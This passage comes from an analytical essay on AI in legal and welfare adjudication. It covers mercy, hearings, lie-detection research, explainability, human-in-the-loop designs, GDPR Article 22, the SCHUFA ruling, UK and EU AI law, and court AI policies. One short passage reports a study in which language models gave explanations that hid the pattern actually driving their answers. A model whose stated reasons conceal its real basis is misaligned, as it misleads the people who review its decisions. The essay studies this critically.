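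This doesn't show that a formalist model would make a good judge. None of these experiments used a rule that clearly produced the wrong result, so we can't learn from them how well judges correct such rules or whether a model would refuse to. A researcher could test both by giving judges and models the claimant's late letter, with or without the diary entry that confirms her story. If they had the power to waive the deadline, wise decision-makers would do so more often when the entry was included, while merely sentimental ones would do so equally often either way.

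### A model trained to show mercy

GPT-4o resisted instructions to consider sympathy, but a developer could train a model to be lenient. Good training examples would be hard to find. Published judgments contain what Posner calls the "official story", and the war crimes experiment suggests that this story can leave out what influenced the judges. A developer could instead train the model on the facts of cases and the sentences judges imposed. The model might then learn to reduce sentences for remorse, but it might also learn to reproduce the racial gap in sentencing.

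A welfare office could avoid this by deciding when the model should be merciful. Suppose it trains the model to halve the penalty for anyone who has lost a parent in the past month. Claimants in the same position would then get the same treatment, which they can't count on from officials with different temperaments. But the office would in effect have written a new rule with a lower penalty for these claimants. That may well be an improvement, but like any other rule, it would miss some cases. Someone who had lost the grandmother who raised her would still need an exception.

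The office could train the model more loosely, to recognise whatever a kind official would, but the model would then be easier to exploit. Claimants, or the language models that write their letters, would learn which stories work. Invented stories can fool officials too, but a story that fools one official may not fool the next. A story that got past the model would work in every office that used it.

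In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) raises the more basic objection that even if a system accurately predicted how a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations with things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. The claimant would get mercy because her letter resembled other letters that had succeeded, not because her father had died.

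The office can partly test whether this is happening. If it rewrites her letter in clumsy English without changing the facts, the penalty should stay the same. If it replaces the dying father with tickets to a football match, the leniency should disappear. A model that passed many such tests would be responding to the right facts, at least in the sense that matters to someone who needs her benefit. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would still object, because he thinks AI judges are undesirable in principle, however accurate.

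Another objection is that mercy must come from someone who could have insisted on the penalty and chose not to. A model has no claim of its own to give up, but neither does the official, who acts for the public. The public could authorise a system to reduce penalties on its behalf. A claimant who only wants the money would have no reason to object, but she might if she had wanted somebody at the office to know about her father and decide to let her off.

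## Being heard, given reasons and judged by someone answerable

If a claimant wants somebody at the office to know about her father, more accurate software won't give her that. According to Premise 4, a right decision needs discretion, and also a hearing and reasons from someone answerable for the result. Hearings and reasons may well prevent mistakes, but people also value them when they don't change the result, so greater accuracy alone can't satisfy that part of the premise.

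### What the right to be heard requires

Most legal systems let a person answer the case against her, but they differ on how and when. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York City had to let welfare recipients speak to the decision-maker before it stopped their payments. The city had allowed written objections, but the Court thought most recipients lacked the education to put their case well on paper. The Court also required an impartial decision-maker who would give reasons and identify the evidence behind them.

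Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the same court let the government stop disability payments without an oral hearing first, because those decisions rested mostly on doctors' reports. American courts now weigh what the person stands to lose, how much a hearing would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. The invented claimant would have a strong case for a hearing under this test, since she lives on the benefit and the file can't show whether she spoke to the receptionist. But under the test, a hearing matters mainly as a way to get the facts right. If a machine could establish them equally well from her letter, her case would be weaker.

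The UK Supreme Court took a different view in *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), a case about prisoners whom the board had refused an oral hearing. Lord Reed held that a hearing also reflects a prisoner's legitimate interest in taking part in a decision about his own future. The board therefore couldn't refuse one just because he was unlikely to win parole.

Legal philosophers have defended this interest in taking part. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) cite Lon Fuller, who thought adjudication was distinctive because the affected person can present evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in her favour. They also cite Jeremy Waldron, who thinks law shows people respect by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them.

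Psychologists have found that people who think a procedure was fair are more likely to accept the result, even if they lost. Having a say can make a procedure seem fairer, even when it comes too late to influence the decision. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students who gave their opinion after the experimenter had already set their workload thought the procedure was fairer than students who gave no opinion.

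This supports the idea that people want recognition as well as influence. It also means that a hearing can help people accept a decision it had no chance of changing. Chen and colleagues note that the effect occurs only if people feel heard, but an office could make them feel heard by acting sympathetically, without being open to changing its decision.

### The robot court experiments

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested whether people see any value in a hearing before a machine. In September 2020, they gave each of 1,710 Americans a short story about a man called John Smith. In one version, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In another, he asks for bail after the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In a third, he awaits sentencing for manslaughter after a bank teller had a fatal heart attack while he was robbing her.

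John lost in every version, but the researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether people could follow the reasoning. In the algorithm's hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. When people could follow the reasoning, the decision-maker used a flowchart that anyone could retrace.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Ratings were 0.466 points lower on average when the decision-maker was an algorithm, 0.297 higher when there was a hearing and 0.305 higher when people could follow the reasoning. If these effects simply add up, the ratings would differ as follows from the rating of a human who holds no hearing and whose reasoning nobody can follow:

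| | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing, reasoning hard to follow | 0 | −0.47 |
| Hearing only | +0.30 | −0.17 |
| Reasoning easy to follow only | +0.31 | −0.16 |
| Both | +0.60 | +0.14 |

An algorithm that offers a hearing and clear reasoning would therefore seem slightly fairer than a human who offers neither, but a human who offers both would still score 0.47 points higher than the algorithm. In these results, machines seem fairer mainly when the alternative is an official who decides from a file without speaking to anyone.

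The preference for humans wasn't detectably stronger for manslaughter sentencing than for a camera refund. It would be surprising if people really didn't distinguish the two, since sentencing requires a moral judgement and checking whether a lens is smudged doesn't. However, the estimate is imprecise, and the true preference could be about 0.65 points stronger for sentencing.

Participants' beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain more of the gap than their beliefs about whether John had a voice or whether the judge understood him. If so, people might come to accept machines that had a good record. The analysis was exploratory, though, and the stories had already described both decision-makers as highly competent. Participants either didn't believe this of the algorithm or didn't think it was enough.

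These participants had nothing at stake, and they gave their opinions two years before ChatGPT appeared. About a quarter of them also misremembered whether John had a hearing, which probably made the effect of hearings look smaller than it was.

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report two later experiments with 7,651 participants, which added a human who consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. They found that this removed the gap even when the human barely examined the recommendation. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

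This is a serious problem for using perceived fairness to choose between procedures. If a cursory human review produces the same rating as a careful one, a court can't use the rating to determine whether anybody considered what John had to say. Perceptions still matter, because a court will have trouble enforcing judgments that people reject.

### Reading faces and voices

A common argument for human hearings is that a judge can watch a witness and tell whether she is lying. Lawyers call a witness's manner, including her expression, voice and posture, her demeanour. Appeal courts often defer to trial judges on credibility, partly because only the trial judge saw the witness's demeanour.

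Research on lie detection gives little support to this practice. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined results from 206 research documents and more than 24,000 people who had tried to distinguish lies from truths without special aids. Participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements. Police officers, judges and others with relevant experience did no better than anyone else.

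Suppose an official judges claimants by their manner and has this average level of skill. He disbelieves 47% of liars and 39% of honest claimants, so he is only 1.2 times as likely to disbelieve a liar as an honest claimant. By comparison, the diary entry in the earlier example was six times as likely if the claimant's story was true. If 20 of every 100 claimants lie, he will disbelieve about 9 liars and 31 honest people, so more than three-quarters of those he disbelieves will have told the truth.

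Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they badly want to be believed, as nearly everyone at a hearing does. The Somali refugee AB smiled while describing torture, and an official who relied on his expression could easily have misjudged him.

Defenders of demeanour can fairly object to applying the 54% figure directly to courts, because many of these experiments used short statements by students with little to lose, while a judge may watch a witness for hours and hear a lawyer question her. But any extra accuracy might come from the questions rather than from watching the witness's face. Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006) studied questioning by 82 Swedish police trainees, who interviewed people who had or hadn't stolen a wallet in a staged theft. Trainees who had learned to hold back the evidence until the suspect had committed himself to a story judged 85% of the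 suspects correctly, compared with 56% for trainees without the training.

The same method would suit the welfare office. The official could ask when the claimant came to the front desk and whom she saw, and only then mention the diary. A language model that questioned her this way wouldn't lose much by being unable to see her face. A model that claimed to read her emotions from a video could make matters worse if officials gave its output more weight than their own impressions.

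There is still a good argument for hearings, though it is not the one judges give most often. A hearing lets someone ask a question that the form's designers didn't think of, and lets the claimant correct a mistake as soon as she hears it.

### Explanations and the Contraband Detector

A person who loses also wants to know why. In *Plausible Cause*, Brennan-Marquez (2017) asks what is wrong with an accurate prediction that comes without an explanation. He imagines a Contraband Detector, a police tool that identifies homes likely to contain illegal weapons. It is right 80% of the time, uses more than a hundred variables and displays only an address. New York police ask a judge for a warrant to search apartment 2L at 285 Court Street, and their only evidence is the tool's record.

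Brennan-Marquez thinks the judge should refuse the search, even though American law requires "probable cause" and an 80% chance seems more than probable. In his view, the police must explain why the facts point to a crime, so that the judge can compare their explanation with the best innocent one. He accepts Schauer's argument that all evidence rests on generalisations, but he thinks the facts in a good case fit together as an account of what happened, which a list of correlated facts may not do.

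He gives the example of a drug-sniffing dog. A well-trained dog's alert usually justifies a search, but one American court rejected an alert largely because the dog had been working in extreme heat and an unfamiliar setting. An officer at the scene could notice the heat, but an officer who receives only an address from the tool has no similar way to tell whether the tool has made a mistake.

Brennan-Marquez's main claim is that explanations let judges protect other values as well as avoid errors. If the detector picked apartment 2L partly because of the tenant's religion or the political meetings he attends, the search would be objectionable even if the police found a gun. A judge who sees only the address and the 80% figure can't check for this. Brennan-Marquez therefore thinks that judges mainly need prudence to weigh conflicting values, and that machines won't be able to replace them just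 by becoming more intelligent.

Selbst (2017) replies in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* that the detector is unrealistically mysterious. Engineers can test a real system, even one too complex to understand completely. To find out whether religion affected the result, they can change that entry, account for correlated entries, and see whether the prediction changes.

Selbst also thinks a demand for "an explanation" is too vague. Courts ask for the explanation that answers a particular worry. When police act on an anonymous tip, judges want signs that it is reliable, but they don't ask how the informant worked out that a crime was taking place. A court worried about discrimination should likewise ask about that, and may not need to know how the whole model works.

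Selbst doubts that narrative adds much. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), the US Supreme Court upheld the stop of a man who had paid $2,100 in cash for plane tickets, flown from Honolulu to Miami for 48 hours and checked no luggage, among other suspicious facts. Brennan-Marquez reads this as reasoning about rival explanations. If it had been Super Bowl weekend, for example, the trip might have looked innocent. Selbst replies that the Super Bowl is just another fact, which a model could use if somebody had included it. He thinks people are useful because they notice facts missing from the model, and that they should be careful not to count again a fact the model has already used.

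Selbst is right about the detector, but his tests are better at showing whether a fact affected a decision than whether it should have. If the welfare office removed the mention of the dying father from the claimant's letter and got the same penalty, she would know that it made no difference. She would still not know why it shouldn't have made a difference, which is what she would want to argue about on appeal.

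### Whether a machine's reasons can justify its decision

A language model can write a page on that question, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks the page wouldn't supply what is missing. He explains why with a thought experiment about two judges. A Martian judge knows the position of every particle in the universe and can predict the ink marks a human judge would have made. A "syntax monster" predicts the same judgment, word for word, from patterns in earlier texts. Both order Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and both are always right about what the human judge would have written.

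When Tom asks why he should pay, the Martian can say only that certain particles were in certain places, and the monster only that certain words tend to follow others. Neither answer is even an attempt to justify the payment. Ebrahimi Afrouzi compares these answers to a human judge telling Tom that she ruled against him because she hadn't had lunch. That might be what caused her decision, but Tom could reasonably laugh and keep his money.

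He accepts that the monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, since her report also depends on causes and correlations. But he thinks a legal decision must rest on a rationale that at least tries to justify it, and that any AI that works from correlations will fail this requirement, however good it becomes.

The difficulty is that one event can have both a cause and a reason. The Martian could also predict the human judge's decision from her particles, and that wouldn't show that she had no reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates that the monster can only match patterns, but this doesn't establish that a language model has the same limit. The Othello experiment suggests that a system trained on sequences may come to represent what they are about. Representing a board is still far from justifying a decision, but the fact that a model works from correlations doesn't settle whether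 it can have reasons.

Paar reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of judging. She argues that a text which reads like a judgment isn't one unless the right process produced it, because a judgment depends partly on how judges decide and on their understanding of why they decide that way. She relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it. For example, if a coin toss decides whether to lift a claimant's penalty, the result may be exactly what the rule requires, but nobody has applied the rule to her case.

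The coin example supports Paar's claim about what judging is, but it doesn't show that people should always prefer a judgment. Someone who thinks a machine would treat her better than the official could accept Paar's definition and still ask for the machine. Paar recognises that a society could make the same choice, though she thinks it would have to rethink the role of judges and even law itself.

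### Volokh's test and judges' published reasons

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Volokh rejects the requirement about process because he would judge a computer only by whether a panel finds its opinions at least as good as a judge's. Readers already assess human judges' opinions in much the same way, since they can't observe a judge's thinking.

This is a strong reply to anyone who says machines can't reason but can't find a fault in what they write. But persuasion is a weaker test than it looks. A panel could read an elegant opinion about three missed appointments and a failure to make contact without learning that the phone was dead. It would need the evidence as well as the opinion. It should also see an equally polished opinion from the same model that reaches the opposite result. If the panel finds both persuasive, its approval reflects the quality of the writing rather than the quality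 of the decision.

Nevada's employment department plans to use generative AI to recommend decisions, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). At least one human referee will review each recommendation and then sign or revise it. If the referee revises it, the department will investigate the discrepancy. AUSPUBLAW asks whether the system will simply supply plausible rationales for referees to approve. A referee who starts with a finished set of reasons may find it harder to notice that a different decision was possible.

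Human judges' reasons may also come after the decision. In 1929, the American judge Joseph Hutcheson admitted that he waited for a hunch and then wrote an opinion to justify it. The judges in the war crimes experiment left the defendant's character out of their written reasons, although it had apparently influenced their decisions.

People who leave out the real reason for a choice may not be hiding it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

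Language models can make a similar mistake. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave two models worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Both models are old, and newer ones may explain themselves better, but a fluent explanation doesn't prove that a model decided for the reasons it gives.

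This creates a dilemma for Ebrahimi Afrouzi. If a valid decision must actually rest on its stated rationale, many human decisions may be invalid too. If a rationale that people can examine and dispute is enough, a language model can offer one. His best reply is probably that human judges fall short of an ideal they are capable of meeting. Some judges change their minds when they try to write an opinion and can't make the argument work, so the duty to give reasons can affect a decision that began as a hunch.

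Published reasons are useful even when they don't describe how the judge decided. They commit her to a principle that the next claimant can quote, and they let an appeal court reverse her if the principle is wrong. Reasons written by a model can do both, but only if the office that issues them treats them as binding in the next case. An office that generates a new rationale for every case might not do that.

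The law does not always require reasons, either. Selbst points out that American juries deliberate in secret, and courts will rarely ask how they reached a verdict. One exception is when a juror relied on racial stereotypes or animus to convict. Anyone who thinks that unexplained decisions are always illegitimate has to explain why a jury may convict someone without giving reasons.

### Someone who could stand in the dock

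One possible answer is that jurors could be defendants themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that people in a democracy should be judged by others who are open to the same kind of judgement. A juror who convicts a man of theft could face a jury herself next year. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson see being judged this way as a form of self-rule and one of the best reasons to keep juries. They add that the legal system won't be ready for robot jurors until robots can also be defendants.

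In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) describe this argument as a reason to keep some decisions human even if machines come to produce better results by every measure. They also argue that the possibility of trading places makes mercy easier, and that mercy cannot be automated.

Role-reversibility fits jury trials better than most other legal decisions. A citizen who decides asylum claims in her own country can't be an asylum applicant there. A well-paid judge could in theory end up claiming benefits, but she probably gives that little thought when she confirms a penalty. Much of today's human adjudication would fail if every decision had to be role-reversible. The principle could instead be treated as an ideal for criminal trials only, but then it would offer little guidance on welfare decisions.

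Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, rejects AI judges but doesn't think the argument from role-reversibility defeats them. He accepts that human judges must be open to judgement themselves, but doubts that machines must be. Role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, he argues, and AI judges might serve those ends in another way. One end may be to prevent a privileged group from judging everyone else under rules that it escapes. A machine has no privileges to protect, so the danger would come from the people who buy it, set it up or can change its results. A legislature could address that by making sure that the same system decides the cases of legislators and officials.

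A related argument is that somebody ought to bear the emotional burden of condemning a person. Sending a defendant to prison is uncomfortable, and the discomfort may make a judge look at the evidence again. It may also be part of taking the defendant seriously. Nobody feels that discomfort when a system imprisons him, and this could seem to show that his imprisonment doesn't matter very much.

People have long felt this weight and looked for ways to reduce it. The legal historian James Whitman argues in *The Origins of Reasonable Doubt* (2008) that Christian jurors once feared damnation if they convicted an innocent man, and that the reasonable doubt rule began partly to reassure them that they could convict safely. Modern judges may use algorithms for a similar purpose. In Kentucky, judges became more willing to grant lenient bail when they could put part of the blame on a recommendation.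 Keeping a human in the decision therefore doesn't guarantee that she will feel responsible for it.

A judge's distress also doesn't help the defendant if her decision is wrong. He benefits more from having someone who must explain the decision, correct it and face consequences for serious misconduct. Human judges aren't always answerable in this way. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved, without a hearing, a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. The girl learned what the operation was only years later. The US Supreme Court held that she couldn't sue him for damages, because judges are immune from such claims over their judicial acts.

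Judges have that immunity partly because a judge who fears lawsuits may favour whichever party is likelier to sue. But it means we can't assume that human judges are answerable merely because they are identifiable people. An agency that used a machine could be easier to hold to account if the law made it pay for every wrongful penalty, or harder if the agency blamed the supplier and the supplier blamed the data. Accountability depends on the rules about responsibility, which a government can write for both human and machine decisions.

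### People who get no hearing

In these arguments, the alternative to a machine is a judge who listens, explains and takes responsibility, but many people never meet such a judge. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) that, where data existed, American courts decided more than 70% of debt collection cases by default over the previous decade. The person sued usually hadn't responded, so the collector won without anyone testing the claim. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, defendants did appear, but the judge typically asked them nothing.

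Delay can make a right to a hearing nearly worthless too. If the invented claimant has to wait a year to tell a judge about her father, she must find a year's rent in the meantime.

Suppose claimants dispute 10,000 penalties a year and the office can afford only 2,000 human hearings. If 15% of claimants had a good reason and officials always find it, the hearings will correct 300 penalties. A machine that interviews all 10,000 but finds only half of the good reasons will correct 750. This invented example shows that much less reliable hearings can help more people if every claimant gets one.

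But if the office then abolishes its human hearings to save money, the 2,000 people who would have had one are worse off, because the machine will correct only 150 of their penalties instead of 300. They will also lose whatever they would have gained from telling a person what happened. The office could avoid this by keeping the hearings and using the machine for the other 8,000 people, but it may be tempted to abolish them anyway, because it could point out that the total number of corrected penalties had still gone up.

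People who don't answer letters are a harder problem, because they may not answer a machine either. Most people in Robodebt's pilots never made contact. Either a system or an official would probably reach more of them by telephoning in the evening and speaking their language than by sending a letter with no phone number on it.

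## Designs and legal tests for keeping a human in the decision

An office that gives some claimants a human hearing and leaves the rest to a machine must still decide what its officials will do. According to Premise 6, a human in the loop supplies what automated systems lack. What a person can supply depends on what she sees, when she sees it and whether she can change the result. The common designs differ on all three.

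| Design | What the person sees, and when | Her power | What the design could preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system drafts and a judge signs | A finished draft with reasons, perhaps before she has a view of her own | She can change anything | Someone answerable, and the rest only if she works through the evidence herself |
| A score advises | A number beside the file, before she decides | She can follow or override it | A hearing, discretion, reasons, and attention to facts the score leaves out |
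| Software decides routine cases and refers odd ones | Only the cases it refers | She decides those cases | Context, individual judgement and discretion, where the record looks odd |
| A person reviews on request | The decision and the complaint, afterwards | She can reverse the decision | A hearing and a fuller story, for people who complain |
| A person decides first, then sees the output | The evidence alone, then the output as a check | She can revise her decision or ignore the output | Everything she contributed before she saw the output |
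| The system stays out of the merits | Evidence that the system has transcribed, translated or sorted | She decides everything | Every contribution, if the sorting settles nothing in dispute |

The last column lists only what each design makes possible, because an official can have the power to change a decision but never use it.

Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a private body that runs arbitrations, has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. If both sides agree, the AI analyses the documents and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. The human is answerable for the award, but whether they contribute anything else depends on whether they read the contract and the letters or only the draft.

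A score contains no findings or reasons for a judge to copy, so she has to supply her own. She can also hold a hearing and learn information that was not entered into the formula.

Referring unusual cases to a person works only if the record shows they are unusual. Suppose an office penalises 1,000 claimants, 150 of whom had a good reason, and the record hints at the reason in only 30 of those cases. A system that refers unusual records to an official can help at most 30 people. Review on request helps more if more than 30 of the 150 ask for it, because they can explain their reasons. An official who decides all 1,000 cases from the same records will also find at most 30, so the office still needs to ask claimants for their reasons, whoever decides and in whatever order.

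A person who decides before seeing the AI's answer can't defer to it. Colin Birss, the senior English judge who used ChatGPT for part of a judgment, now recommends AI for checking judgments. In Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*, he says the tool helps him but doesn't judge the case. Judges also use AI to anonymise judgments. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports that the judge writes the judgment in the normal way, and the tool then suggests changes that she can use or ignore. Deciding first saves no time on the decision itself, so it has little appeal for a court that wants AI to clear a backlog.

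Senior judges most often describe a design that keeps the AI system out of decisions on the merits. Baroness Carr, the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, told a parliamentary committee that the courts want "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art", according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). It is difficult to decide which tasks are routine enough to leave to AI.

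### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22(1) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. A separate EU directive has a similar rule for criminal justice.

Article 22 has three exceptions:

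- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects her rights.
- She has explicitly consented.

Even under these exceptions, the person affected must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A welfare office could therefore fully automate its penalties if a law authorised it and claimants could get a human review on request. The rules are stricter for sensitive information, such as health data.

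An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with one version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman the court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

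The Court set out three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, so the main question was whether a score could be a decision. The Court held that a score is a decision if the third party receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

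The Court wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't have demanded that SCHUFA explain the logic, because SCHUFA wouldn't have made a decision. The bank couldn't have explained the logic either, since it generally didn't have that information. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

Under this ruling, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 merely by having another organisation act on its score. If a contractor sold the welfare office a score, and officials cut the benefit of almost everyone who scored badly, the contractor's calculation would probably count as the decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Loomis*, where it let the judge consider a score because the score hadn't determined the sentence.

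In the SCHUFA ruling, the Court gave no figure for how often people must follow a score before they "draw strongly" on it. An official who follows it in 95% of cases may be deferring to it, or may have checked every case and agreed. The Court's reasoning fits less well when one office both calculates the score and makes the decision, because that office can explain both. A court would then have to ask whether the official contributed enough for the decision not to be solely automated, and the ruling gives no method for measuring that contribution.

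### "Meaningful human involvement" in UK law

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after leaving the EU. Under the new Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant effect. The rules therefore still apply when an official signs an automated penalty without considering it.

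The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relied on profiling (the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone). It also lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects reviewers to have appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence. An official with all four could still have only two minutes per file, so an office should also check whether reviewers have enough time.

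The Act defines human involvement more clearly than the GDPR but requires it in fewer cases. The old article prohibited solely automated decisions unless an exception applied. According to Public Law Project, a legal charity that gave evidence on the bill, the new rules keep that restriction only for decisions that use special category data, which includes information about health, religion and ethnic origin. For other significant decisions, an organisation can make the decision without human involvement, but it must tell the person affected about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and challenge the result.

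The invented claimant's record contains no such data, so under UK law an office could impose her penalty automatically if it provided those safeguards. If she wrote that she had also been ill on the third date, and the system used that information, the decision would involve health data and the stricter rule would apply, though that rule also has exceptions. In some cases, then, the law would require a person to be involved because the system had used more information about the claimant. This makes sense as protection for sensitive data, but it is an odd way to protect her from a decision that leaves out her explanation.

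The police and other law enforcement bodies have similar duties, with an exemption for reasons such as national security or the need to avoid obstructing an inquiry. *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a guide from nibusinessinfo, explains that when the exemption is used, someone must reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. The ICO confirms that all of the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

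### The EU AI Act and the administration of justice

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. Point 8(a) of its Annex III covers systems that help judges or other judicial authorities research and interpret the facts and the law, and apply the law to a particular case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. A product like the American Arbitration Association's would probably be covered if a European arbitration body used it. The annex has separate entries for systems used by benefits offices and asylum authorities.

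These systems are "high-risk", which means they are legal but must meet extra requirements. Recital 61 adds that AI may support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". This sentence is weaker than a prohibition because a recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own.

In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpreted point 8(a) as covering systems that help with either part of the work, even though the Act joins the two parts with "and". The Commission also thinks that adding a human doesn't change a system's classification. A person's involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but a system that drafts judgments is high-risk under the AI Act however carefully the judge reads the drafts. It must then meet the Act's requirements for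 high-risk systems, which include human oversight.

A system in a high-risk category can still be exempt if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment or improves work that a person has already finished. This exemption isn't available to systems that profile people. The draft gives these examples:

| What the system does for a judge | The Commission's draft view |
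|---|---|
| Drafts judgments, including in small claims | High-risk |
| Selects precedents from the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Extracts facts, finds similar cases and suggests text for the decision | High-risk as a whole, although extracting and grouping facts could be exempt on its own |
| Checks a finished draft for factual questions it doesn't address | Exempt, if it doesn't suggest the answers |
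| Sorts incoming claims by type of case | Exempt, unless it also recommends whether to admit them |
| Transcribes a hearing | Outside point 8(a) |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Outside point 8(a) |

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking) and stop the system. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

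These provisions come closer than Article 22 to describing a useful reviewer, but they still concern her ability to intervene. A judge could have every ability they list and sign each draft without reading it.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. Mondaq reports that the EU agreed in principle in May 2026 to postpone them, including those for the administration of justice. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the change became law on 27 July 2026, and the Annex III duties will now apply from 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Commission's guidelines as still a draft and found no timetable for adopting them. The guidelines won't be binding even when final. European judges who use AI before December 2027 must therefore look mainly to data protection law, national law and their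 own courts' policies.

### How courts draw the line

The main policy for England and Wales is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued on 9 October 2026. It supplements the judiciary's existing guidance on AI and isn't legislation. According to Scottish Legal News' summary, *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026), AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools with web access disabled, and a steering group under the lead AI judge must first assess new products and uses.

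A rule against using AI for analysis may still permit many other uses. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* describes training materials that encourage UK immigration judges to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot before hearings. Copilot can summarise the evidence, create a timeline and list the issues in dispute, and judges can use that list to fill in a template for the decision. They can later use it to check for points their decision has missed. They must not use it for analysis, and the courts service maintains that it doesn't contribute to weighing evidence or arguments.

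Checking a finished decision fits the design in which the human decides first. Listing the disputed issues in advance is harder to classify. If the claimant's appeal contained one confused sentence about a receptionist, the tool would have to work out whether that was a disputed issue. That looks like analysis, even though the tool wouldn't be weighing any evidence. The tribunals also have a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, so a judge may have little time to look for an issue that isn't on the list.

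Sir Geoffrey Vos, whom Birss is to succeed as head of civil justice, would limit AI by type of case instead of by task, and let machines decide routine disputes if the parties consented. Some British judges seem to share part of this view. Smith's *No judicial drones* describes a 2025 study of twelve judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. The judges saw some potential for AI to resolve small claims completely, and one contrasted a £500 dispute over a second-hand car with sending somebody to prison.

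Vos's approach has a practical advantage, because it is easier to check whether a case is a small claim than whether a tool has displaced a judge's reasoning. But a claim's value is a poor guide to how much it depends on a story. A £500 penalty could depend entirely on why someone missed an appointment, while a large commercial claim may depend on a date in a contract.

Indian courts have written some of the strictest rules. The Kerala High Court's 2025 policy for the state's district courts prohibits judges from using AI to arrive at any findings, reliefs, orders or judgments. The Gujarat High Court's policy bars AI from drafting orders and from sentencing but, according to an opinion article in Deccan Herald, allows it for research and support in drafting. The distinction between drafting an order and supporting its drafting may be hard to apply. A judge who asks a model to improve her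 wording is getting support, but the article warns that changes of language and tone can also change the substance.

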